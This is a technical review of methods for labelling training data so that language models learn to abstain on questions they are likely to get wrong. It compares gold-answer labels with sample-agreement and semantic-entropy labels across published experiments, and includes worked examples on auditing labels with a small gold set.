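The cautious model looks best on risk and wrong answers, and the bold one looks best on the last three rows. None of the rows shows which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the bold model might also be 99% right on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. Testing this requires comparing risk at matched coverage, which means making both models answer equally often.

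The rows give different results because their measures score abstentions differently. The share of all questions answered correctly counts an abstention the same as an error, the share answered incorrectly counts it the same as a right answer, and accuracy on the answered questions leaves abstentions out. Zhang and colleagues used this last measure for the version of R-Tuning that replaces answers with refusals. LLaMA-7B was right on 46% of the MMLU questions it answered, compared with 33% of all questions after ordinary fine-tuning. But it answered fewer than 10% of the questions, so it was right on only about 4% of the whole test.

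An explicit penalty for errors makes the choice of measure less arbitrary. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, set a threshold τ and give 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above τ. The bold model averages 0.20 points per question with τ at 0.65 and −0.04 with τ at 0.95, while the cautious one averages 0.017 and 0.002.

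None of the three comparisons of labels measured risk at matched coverage.

### R-Tuning: which questions to mark "unsure"

The oldest comparison, from 2023, is between R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U. R-Tuning marks a question "unsure" if the model's single answer is wrong, while R-Tuning-U marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers. Zhang and colleagues scored both by average precision. They ranked the test answers by confidence, calculated the share of answers that were right from the top of the list down to each right answer, and averaged those shares. If two of four answers are right and they rank first and third, the score is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If they rank third and fourth, it is 0.42.

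The table gives average precision out of 100, with gold labels first and agreement labels second. "New" means subject areas that the training questions didn't cover.

| Model | ParaRel, familiar | ParaRel, new | MMLU, familiar | MMLU, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 93.2 / 93.3 | 69.4 / 72.0 | 25.0 / 24.6 | 24.8 / 25.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 93.6 / 94.4 | 74.6 / 76.4 | 59.1 / 64.7 | 68.7 / 67.7 |
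| LLaMA-13B | 94.4 / 95.4 | 77.3 / 80.9 | 68.9 / 66.0 | 77.4 / 72.7 |

Agreement labels did better than gold-answer labels in all six ParaRel comparisons, by 1.6 points on average, but in only two of the six on MMLU. The 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores mean little, because a model that guesses among four options and ranks its guesses at random would also score about 25.

Average precision has no cutoff, so it avoids the problem with coverage, but it rises with accuracy as well as with better ranking. Both versions also learned the gold answers. The experiment therefore shows that agreement is a good way to pick the uncertain questions, but not how well a developer would do without an answer key.

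### Semantic entropy against one graded answer

Tjandra and colleagues removed that difference in 2024. Neither kind of label put gold answers into the targets, so only the choice of questions to decline varied. These are average distances from ideal behaviour for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where lower is better:

| Setting | Gold labels | Semantic entropy, Llama-3-70B | Semantic entropy, DeBERTa | No training |
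|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same dataset | 0.399 | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Sentences, other datasets | 0.438 | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.469 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.467 |
| Short answers, other datasets | 0.508 | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.525 |

With Llama-3-70B as the entailment model, training on semantic entropy labels gave better average results than training on gold labels in all four settings. It also gave better results in 33 of the 36 pairings of training and test data that make up those averages. Training on gold labels made the model worse in three of the four settings.

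Agreement labels reduced the distance by 7% to 9% compared with gold labels, a smaller lead than the paper's introduction suggests. The "up to 30.1%" reduction given there compares semantic entropy with string entropy.

Most of that lead comes from two of the training sets. This table averages the sentence-length results over all four test datasets, according to the dataset used for training:

| Training dataset | Wrong before training | Gold labels | Semantic entropy, Llama-3-70B | No training |
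|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 19% | 0.366 | 0.368 | 0.388 |
| BioASQ | 32% | 0.389 | 0.380 | 0.394 |
| Natural Questions | 45% | 0.428 | 0.373 | 0.380 |
| SQuAD | 58% | 0.452 | 0.380 | 0.387 |

The error rate also determines what share of gold labels are "abstain". When that share was 19%, the two kinds of label did equally well. As it rose, results with gold labels got steadily worse, while results with semantic entropy hardly changed. The model trained on SQuAD's gold labels did badly even on BioASQ, with a distance of 0.451 compared with 0.318 without training, which suggests it had learned to decline to answer far too often. Short answers show a similar pattern, except that gold labels also did clearly worse after training on TriviaQA. One of the TriviaQA results varied a lot between training runs.

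Tjandra and colleagues tuned the semantic entropy threshold with gold answers, so they could pick a version that declined less. The gold labels came from grading a single response and had no threshold to adjust. Sampling ten responses and requiring, say, at least three correct ones would have given the gold labels an adjustable threshold too. Some of the apparent advantage of agreement may therefore come from tuning.

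### Gold labels win on ParaRel

An and Xu included three kinds of supervised training as baselines for FISCORE in 2025. The training questions all came from ParaRel. The reliability score starts from five counts:

| | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before training | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Wrong before training | – | N₄ | N₅ |

answering score = 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

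declining score = 2N₅ / (2N₅ + N₃ + N₄)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the scores for answering and declining. Suppose a model got 600 of 1,000 questions right before training. If the trained model declines 100 of those and 300 of the 400 it got wrong, and answers the rest as before, it scores 0.83 for answering, 0.75 for declining and 0.79 overall. The table shows reliability scores out of 100. The last column shows the untrained model's scores with the same prompt, which invites it to say "I don't know" and includes three examples of doing so.

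| Model and test set | Gold labels | String entropy | Semantic entropy | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ParaRel | 79.0 | 75.2 | 76.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 49.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 43.5 | 44.5 | 40.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama, SciQ | 39.5 | 49.8 | 31.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen, ParaRel | 82.7 | 70.1 | 76.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 54.4 | 51.0 | 45.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 38.7 | 46.7 | 47.2 | 43.3 |
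| Qwen, SciQ | 48.3 | 47.8 | 54.0 | 24.5 |

On ParaRel, gold labels outperformed semantic entropy by 2.4 points for Llama and 6.2 for Qwen. On the other datasets, gold labels did better in four of six comparisons, and string entropy sometimes did better than both.

The results on the other datasets are weak evidence about which labels are better, because all three kinds did badly there. The share of TriviaQA questions that Llama answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 26.3% with gold labels and to 24.0% with semantic entropy. Given those shares, the two models' distances from ideal behaviour, on the measure used by Tjandra and colleagues, would be at least 0.52 and 0.54 even if the models had made no errors. The distance for a model that answers everything is 0.32, so training made both models much worse by this measure.

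### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict most on ParaRel, which two of the studies used to compare R-Tuning with R-Tuning-U. In the 2023 experiments, agreement labels were ahead by up to one point on familiar subjects. In An and Xu's experiments, they were behind by 3.8 points for Llama and 12.6 for Qwen. The models and targets differed between the two studies, but the choice of measure probably matters too. Average precision depends only on how well a model ranks its answers, while the reliability score depends on one fixed set of refusals. A model that ranks its answers well can therefore still get a poor reliability score if it declines too many or too few questions.

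The choice of entailment model explains less than one might expect. An and Xu clustered answers with DeBERTa, which Tjandra and colleagues found much weaker than Llama-3-70B on full-sentence answers. But An and Xu asked for answers as short as possible. On short answers from the training dataset, DeBERTa did as well as the larger model, and agreement labels made with it still beat gold labels.

ParaRel may favour gold labels. Its questions follow a limited number of patterns, such as asking which country someone is a citizen of, and An and Xu tested on the same kinds of question they trained on. A model can do well on such a test by learning which patterns it usually gets wrong. It can learn this directly from gold labels, but from agreement labels only where its wrong answers also vary between samples. Correctness probes seem to learn similar shortcuts, which fail on other datasets.

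The amount of training data also differed. An and Xu used 15,000 questions, while Tjandra and colleagues used 2,000 from each dataset. Labels that depend partly on luck do less harm when there are many of them. All of these experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Tjandra and colleagues used only one model, so it is unclear which labels would work better for a large current model.

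### How gold labels can be wrong

If the grading is right, a gold label based on the standard response adds no label noise, but it can still misrepresent what the model knows.

**Lucky guesses.** LLaMA-7B answered 26.8% of the familiar MMLU questions correctly before training. If it knew some answers and guessed evenly among four options on the rest, it knew only about 24 of every 1,000 and guessed another 244 correctly. About nine tenths of the "sure" labels it got from gold answers would then be lucky guesses. For LLaMA-13B, which got 41.4% right, just under half would be. Agreement labels can catch these guesses, because a guessing model should pick different letters on different tries. That fits the 5.6-point lead of agreement labels for LLaMA-7B on familiar MMLU subjects. But gold labels did better for LLaMA-13B on both halves of the test, so lucky guesses can't fully explain the difference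 between the two kinds of labels.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues had people check 300 outputs that language models had graded against gold answers. The small open model gpt-oss-20b rejected 25 right answers and accepted only one output that wasn't right, while Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected one right answer and accepted 21 outputs that weren't right. Training on gpt-oss-20b's labels would teach a model to decline questions it can answer, and using Gemini's would add false answers to the training targets. Plain string matching has problems too. In one of An and Xu's examples, the question asks for Coca-Cola's juice brand, and the gold answer is just "maid".

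Tjandra and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were training, both to grade answers for the gold labels and to score the trained models. If the grader consistently rejected some kinds of correct answer, the same error would affect both the gold labels and the test scores, and could even raise the scores of models trained on gold labels. Only the grader's inconsistent errors would clearly put gold labels at a disadvantage.

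If each gold label comes from grading a single response, a question the model gets right 60% of the time can get the same label as one it always gets right. Suppose a training set contains 100 very similar questions, and the model has a 60% chance of getting each one right. About 60 will be labelled "answer" and 40 "abstain", though nothing about the questions separates the two groups. With enough data, the model would learn to decline with 40% probability, so at temperature zero it would answer all 100. That is sensible if errors and refusals are equally bad. But if the model makes seven passes through a small set of questions, it may instead memorise which 40 to decline, which doesn't help it with new questions.

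Agreement scores would be nearly the same for all 100, so most would get the same label. Tjandra and colleagues give a similar explanation, that semantic entropy is a clearer signal to learn from than correctness on one try. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't separate it from the effect of the tuned threshold. One test would be to choose an entropy threshold that gives exactly as many "abstain" labels as the gold answers do. Asaria and colleagues did roughly this with token probabilities and found no detectable advantage for gold labels.

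### Is abstention training needed at all?

An and Xu's prompt-only results raise doubts about how much training on either kind of label helps. On the three datasets not used for training, the untrained model with the same prompt beat the model trained on gold labels in four of six comparisons and the one trained on semantic-entropy labels in three. But prompting alone was unreliable, scoring only 24.5 for Qwen on SciQ.

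A stronger alternative is to sample several answers when the user asks a question and withhold the reply if the answers disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (a different team from R-Tuning's) tested this in October 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. All the models reasoned briefly before answering. For each question, they computed semantic entropy from ten samples, then set the entropy threshold for withholding a reply so that the untrained model answered exactly as often as a model trained to abstain.

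They also tested their own proposal, Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). It trains the model only for accuracy and decides afterwards which answers to withhold. The table gives average risk in percent over the nine model-dataset pairs. "Probe" is a correctness probe, and UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the incentive to abstain during training.

| Matched to | Trained to abstain | Untrained, entropy | Untrained, probe | TAPS, entropy | TAPS, probe |
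|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

All three abstention methods used gold answers. Even so, semantic entropy on an untrained model had lower risk than R-Tuning in all nine settings. R-Tuning also trains the model to state facts it didn't know, which may have made its other answers less reliable. Part of the difference may therefore come from R-Tuning's answers rather than its choice of what to decline.

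TruthRL, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, was 4.4 points better than semantic entropy. Their decomposition of risk, which separates better answers from better refusals, explains why. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the published percentages work out as follows per 1,000 questions:

| | Semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before | 398 | 398 |
| Questions declined | 273 | 273 |
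| Declined that had been wrong | 237 | 235 |
| Net errors corrected | 0 | 45 |
| Errors left among 727 answers | 161 | 118 |
| Risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

The two methods were about equally good at choosing what to decline, and all of TruthRL's advantage came from the 45 corrected answers. Over all nine settings, 84.6% of the questions declined under semantic entropy had been answered wrongly before, against 84.3% under TruthRL. The difference in any one setting was at most 1.4 points in either direction.

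Those percentages need a baseline because the models were wrong so often. Based on the published figures, declining questions at random would have scored about 55%. Using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens scored only slightly higher, at 59.5%, while asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 74.8%. Both methods' 84% is well above these scores, but it is less impressive on PopQA, where roughly 80% of Qwen2.5's answers were wrong to begin with.

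Small differences in refusal accuracy also matter more when a model answers rarely. Qwen3-8B answered a fifth of the PopQA questions, so it declined four for every one it answered. TruthRL's refusals there were one point less accurate than semantic entropy's, which added about four points to TruthRL's risk and outweighed its better answers.

### What this implies for agreement labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used semantic entropy only to filter answers, not to label training data. Their result supports half the case for agreement labels, because on familiar kinds of question, agreement identifies the model's errors about as well as a policy trained on gold answers does. A model that learned to reproduce the filter's decisions perfectly would decline questions equally well.

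A model trained on agreement labels is unlikely to reproduce them perfectly, because it has to decide from the question without seeing ten samples. Semantic-entropy probes face the same task, and they detect errors less well than sampled entropy does. Agreement labels also can't supply the corrected answers that gave TruthRL its advantage, since their targets contain no new facts. Training on them would therefore at best roughly match the results in the "Untrained, entropy" column, with about a tenth of the computation per user question.

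Matching coverage also hides a weakness of agreement. Many questions have an entropy of exactly zero, and when the target coverage fell within this group, the researchers picked among the tied questions at random. An agreement threshold can't separate tied questions. If 40% of questions have perfect agreement, even the strictest threshold answers all of them, including those where every sample gives the same wrong answer.

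Gold-answer labels become more useful after the model has been trained on gold answers to improve its accuracy. Before accuracy training, semantic entropy had slightly lower average risk than the gold-trained probe in all three rows of the table. Afterwards, the probe's average risk was lower by 1.4 to 3 points. Accuracy training made agreement a much weaker signal for Llama on some datasets, but the probe could be refitted to the changed model. A developer with some gold answers can also use both agreement and gold-answer labels, as Ni and colleagues do in their EliCal method.

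A selector trained on gold answers may also not carry over to other questions. Terven and colleagues kept Qwen3-14B's answers fixed and trained a second copy of the model to judge them, using 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions graded by exact match. Compared with the original model's own estimate of whether an answer was true, this selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the model itself to abstain, with the same scoring rule, brought no consistent gain. On Natural Questions, the selector did better than the original estimate, but the penalties for its errors were so large that declining every question would have scored higher. Terven and colleagues didn't test agreement among samples, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so neither study shows whether agreement would have worked better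 on the unfamiliar questions.

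## Checking and correcting agreement labels with a few gold answers

A developer who can't afford gold answers for a whole training set may still be able to buy a few hundred. At the prices assumed for the hospital, 400 gold answers cost $1,200, compared with $30,000 for all 10,000 questions. Those 400 answers are enough to estimate how many agreement labels are wrong, and sometimes to correct the wrong ones.

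### Auditing both labels

1. Draw 200 questions at random from those labelled "answer" and 200 from those labelled "abstain". Count several wordings of the same question as one.
2. Have an expert write the gold answers without seeing the labels or the model's responses.
3. Compare each standard response with the gold answer. Do this for the "abstain" questions too, even though their standard responses aren't training targets.
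4. Count an "answer" label as wrong if the standard response is wrong, and an "abstain" label as wrong if the standard response is right.
5. Compute the two error rates separately, with a 95% interval for each: p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).
6. Break the errors down by topic and by how many samples agreed.

If 36 of the 200 "answer" labels are wrong, the error rate is 18%, with an interval of roughly 13% to 23%. If the hospital has 6,600 "answer" labels, about 1,190 of its training targets are false, though the number could plausibly be from 840 to 1,540. Halving the interval would take 800 questions instead of 200.

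Suppose also that 50 of the 200 "abstain" labels are wrong, or 25% (19% to 31%). Since 66% of all labels are "answer", total label noise is 0.66 × 18% + 0.34 × 25%, or about 20%.

A strict automatic grader can inflate the "answer" error rate. Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 responses graded by exact matching. The reviewer confirmed all 64 that exact matching had marked right, but also accepted 40 of the 62 it had marked wrong. The researchers chose the sample to cover particular kinds of cases, so these numbers don't give an overall error rate. Still, it makes sense to check every rejection by hand. If 12 of the 36 "wrong" responses turn out to be correct answers worded differently, the error rate falls to 12%.

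The gold answers need checking too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* describes a GPQA question that all four tested models answered with D, although the listed answer is B. The models may share a mistake or the answer key may be wrong, so a second expert should review such cases.

An audit applies only to the model and prompt it used. In the same study, 39% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong when it answered directly, and 28% were wrong when it reasoned step by step.

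### Errors by topic

Suppose the 200 "answer" questions cover five topics with 40 questions each, and 22 of the 36 errors are about the hospital's own protocols, where the model keeps giving the national guideline instead. The error rate is 55% on protocol questions (about 40% to 70%) and 9% on the other four topics combined (about 4% to 13%), so the overall rate of 18% is a poor estimate for either group.

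Small groups can also have high error rates by chance. If the true error rate were 18% in each of ten topics, with 20 questions checked per topic, there would be a 42% chance that at least one topic had seven or more errors. The developer should confirm a topic's high error rate on new questions before changing its labels.

### What each finding should change

Reading the ten samples behind each wrong label usually shows what to change.

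| Finding | What to change |
|---|---|
| Wrong "answer" labels whose samples differ in meaning | Clusterer: make the test stricter |
| Wrong "abstain" labels whose samples differ only in wording | Clusterer: loosen the test or ask for shorter answers |
| Wrong "answer" labels that barely met the agreement rule | Threshold: require more agreement |
| Wrong "abstain" labels that just missed it | Threshold: require less agreement |
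| Labels that change when the model is sampled again | Sampling: draw more samples |
| Unanimous wrong answers concentrated in one topic | Topic coverage: buy gold answers there, or override the labels |
| Unanimous wrong answers in every topic | Use a signal other than agreement |

Ten samples on a multiple-choice question can agree partly because of an option's position if the options are always in the same order. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer kept the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Multiple-choice options may therefore need to be shuffled between samples, which should expose the effect of position as disagreement.

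### EliCal: agreement first, then gold answers

Ni and colleagues use gold answers to correct a model's confidence instead of its individual labels. Their method, Elicitation-Then-Calibration (EliCal), trains a model to predict a confidence score from the question alone, before it answers. They freeze the original model, add a rank-8 LoRA adapter to all its linear layers, and attach a small linear head. The head turns the last question token's final hidden state into the score. Training minimises the squared difference between the score and a target, in two stages:

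1. **Elicitation.** The target is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the standard response. This stage uses all 567,647 HonestyBench training questions and no gold answers.
2. **Calibration.** Training continues with the same adapter and head on a small set of questions, for example 1,000. The target is now the share of the 20 samples that match the gold answer.

If a model's standard response is that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and 18 of its 20 samples agree while the other two give 1869, the first-stage target is 0.9. The second-stage target is 0.1, because only two samples match the gold answer, 1869. Checking all 20 samples against the gold answer gives more information than marking one response right or wrong.

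The table shows average AUROCs for telling right from wrong standard responses, on test questions from the five datasets used in training.

| Model | Sampled agreement | Elicitation only | 1,000 gold labels only | EliCal with 1,000 | All gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.736 | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.739 | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.833 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.746 | 0.723 | 0.793 | 0.844 | 0.870 |
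| Llama-3-8B | 0.774 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.795 | 0.833 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, EliCal with 1,000 gold labels reached 98% of the AUROC from training on all the gold labels. Random guessing would reach 58% of it, so the 98% overstates how well EliCal did. EliCal's improvement over random guessing was 95% of the improvement from training on all the gold labels for Qwen2.5-7B, and 89% for Llama.

Elicitation improved on 1,000 gold labels alone in every case, adding 11 AUROC points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 5 for the 32-billion-parameter one and for Llama. Sampling when the user asks was still better on some questions. On TriviaQA, sampled agreement scored 0.902 for Qwen2.5-7B, while EliCal scored 0.875 and full supervision 0.890.

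EliCal kept its advantage on new questions. On five other factual datasets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.845 with EliCal and 0.773 with 1,000 gold labels alone. Most of these questions also come from Wikipedia, so MMLU's multiple-choice questions are a harder test. EliCal stayed ahead on MMLU even when the gold-only version used every training label. With all the labels, the two were almost equal on familiar datasets, so elicitation seems to teach the model something that helps with a new question format.

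Ni and colleagues also varied parts of the method:

- **Samples per question.** After calibration with 1,000 gold labels, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.844 or 0.845 whether elicitation used 2, 5, 10 or 20 samples. Two would have cut the sampling by nine tenths.
- **Questions for elicitation.** More questions improved the results of the first stage, but each increase helped less.
- **A linear head without the adapter.** Both methods did worse this way, but EliCal still beat gold labels alone, especially with few labels.

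The results also depend on gold answers beyond the 1,000. The researchers used scores on the familiar test sets to choose which checkpoints to keep. In a separate test that turned confidence into a yes-or-no prediction, they used 20% of each test set to choose the cutoff. For the familiar datasets alone, that is about 7,600 more questions with gold answers.

### Ranking and level

Confidence scores can rank questions correctly and still be too high or too low. If a model is right 70% of the time when its agreement is 0.9 and 30% of the time when it is 0.5, the ranking is good but both scores are 0.2 too high.

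A developer can sometimes correct the level of the agreement labels with only two numbers, a scale and a shift, estimated from a few hundred gold answers. Learning to rank many different questions takes far more examples, but agreement can supply them without gold answers.

Terven and colleagues show the effect of correcting only the level of the scores, although their score was the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, not agreement. Adjusting it with 500 gold answers reduced coverage on TriviaQA from 71.0% to 20.2% and risk from 35.7% to 23.0%. The AUROC stayed at 0.779, because the adjustment didn't change the ranking. Fitting the same kind of adjustment to 8,000 more graded answers changed almost nothing. A selector trained on those 8,000 answers ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852.

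In EliCal, the second stage, which trains on gold labels, changed the ranking as well as the level of confidence. Gold labels alone didn't set the level well. Ni and colleagues measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in ten confidence bands. For Qwen2.5-7B on familiar datasets, the average gap was 0.13 after elicitation alone, 0.15 with 1,000 gold labels alone and 0.05 with both stages.

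### Does calibration repair consistent errors?

These results are for Qwen2.5-7B. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA ask questions that require combining several facts.

| Dataset | AUROC after elicitation | AUROC after calibration | Confidence gap before | Confidence gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Natural Questions | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
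| ParaRel | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Calibration lowered average confidence and also sharply improved the ranking on ParaRel and 2WikiMultihopQA. Agreement predicted correctness poorly on those datasets, so calibration probably lowered the scores of some wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

The table can't show how many. The AUROC would also rise if calibration raised the scores of correct answers to questions where the samples disagreed. The model may also have learned which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, without learning to recognise errors within each kind. Ni and colleagues don't report results for questions with perfect agreement, so the effect on consistent errors is unmeasured.

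A developer can test this on the 200 audited "answer" questions, provided that none of them were used in calibration. Suppose the average scores come out in one of these two ways:

| | 164 right | 36 wrong | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| After, if only the level changes | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| After, if errors are repaired | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

In both outcomes, average confidence falls to match the 82% accuracy. But a cutoff can remove many of the errors and keep most of the right answers only if the right answers tend to have higher confidence than the wrong ones. The developer should therefore compute the AUROC within this group, and within each topic, to check that the model hasn't just learned to lower its confidence on one subject.

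### Other uses for a small gold set

**Setting the threshold.** A developer can compute accuracy at each level of agreement before any training. Suppose all ten samples matched on 160 of the 200 "answer" questions, and 25 of those 160 standard responses were wrong. Of the other 40, 11 were wrong. Requiring unanimity would lower the share of wrong answers from 18% to 16%, but would also discard 29 right answers. No agreement threshold can lower that share further. Training a model at each threshold, as Tjandra and colleagues did, takes more computation but measures the trained model's behaviour.

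**Overriding a topic.** Questions about the hospital's protocols account for 1,320 of its 6,600 "answer" labels. At an error rate of 55%, 726 of these are wrong. Changing all 1,320 to "abstain" halves the share of wrong labels in the "answer" group, from 18% to 9%, but it also mislabels 594 questions that the model answered correctly. Total label noise therefore falls only from 20% to 19%. Buying gold answers for the whole topic would cost about $4,000 and reduce total noise to 13%.

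If a false answer is k times as bad as a needless refusal, overriding a topic makes sense when its error rate is above 1/(1 + k). For k = 3, the cutoff is 25%.

**Training a correctness probe.** *The Confidence Manifold* found that a simple probe can work with few labels. The probe averages the hidden states of right answers and of wrong answers, then classifies a new answer by which average its hidden state is closer to. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. On Qwen2-7B with 400 labels, it reached 0.907, slightly above the 0.894 of an ordinary trained probe. A probe may do worse on the model's own responses, which these tests didn't use. A small gold set also contains few consistent errors. An audit of 200 "answer" labels supplies only 36.

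*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a few gold-labelled answers to train a detector, which then labels more answers for further training. The method learns a single vector that, when added to a model's hidden states at one layer, pulls right and wrong answers into separate groups. It starts with 32 gold-labelled answers on TruthfulQA, or 64 on other datasets. The detector then labels unlabelled answers, in the same proportion of right to wrong as in the gold set. The method keeps the 128 most confident of these new labels and trains again.

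| AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.594 | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.607 |
| Few gold labels | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| Few gold labels plus 128 automatic ones | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| All gold labels | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

About 95% of the 128 automatic labels were right on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA, and accuracy fell as the number of labels grew. The method also used 100 further labelled questions for validation, so the minimum number of labelled questions is closer to 132 than 32. With only 32 answers, the estimated proportion of right answers is also uncertain. If half are right, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 67%.

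Park and colleagues didn't use agreement. A developer could combine the methods by labeling a question "answer" only if agreement is high and the detector also accepts the standard response. This could catch some errors that the model repeats across samples, but none of these studies trained a model to abstain using such labels.

### Choosing by the number of gold answers

The ranges below are rough because the studies used different models and tests. "Measured" refers to the result in the original experiment, and "inferred" refers to applying that result to agreement labels.

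| Gold answers | Reasonable use | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strict agreement rule and a hand check of the clusters | Agreement predicts correctness on average | The labels will be good enough for this set of questions |
| 50 to 150 | Rough audit, or a simple detector | Detectors can work with this few labels | They will find consistent errors in the developer's own data |
| 200 to 500 | Audit both labels, set the threshold, find bad topics | 500 gold answers can correct the level of a confidence score | Overriding bad topics will improve the trained model |
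| About 1,000 | EliCal, with 200 more kept for the audit | EliCal ranks answers much better than the same gold labels alone | Thresholding its scores will give better abstention labels |
| 2,000 or more | Train an answer selector | A selector cut risk and raised coverage on TriviaQA | It will work on unfamiliar questions, though results on Natural Questions were poor |
| The whole training set | Gold labels, perhaps after elicitation | With all labels, elicitation added little on familiar datasets but helped on MMLU | Gold labels will train a better abstaining model than agreement labels |

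With 100 gold answers split evenly between the two labels, a measured error rate of 18% for either label has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect badly wrong labels but not to compare two thresholds. Whatever the size of the audit, the developer should keep its questions out of training and threshold selection, or the corrected labels will look better than they are.
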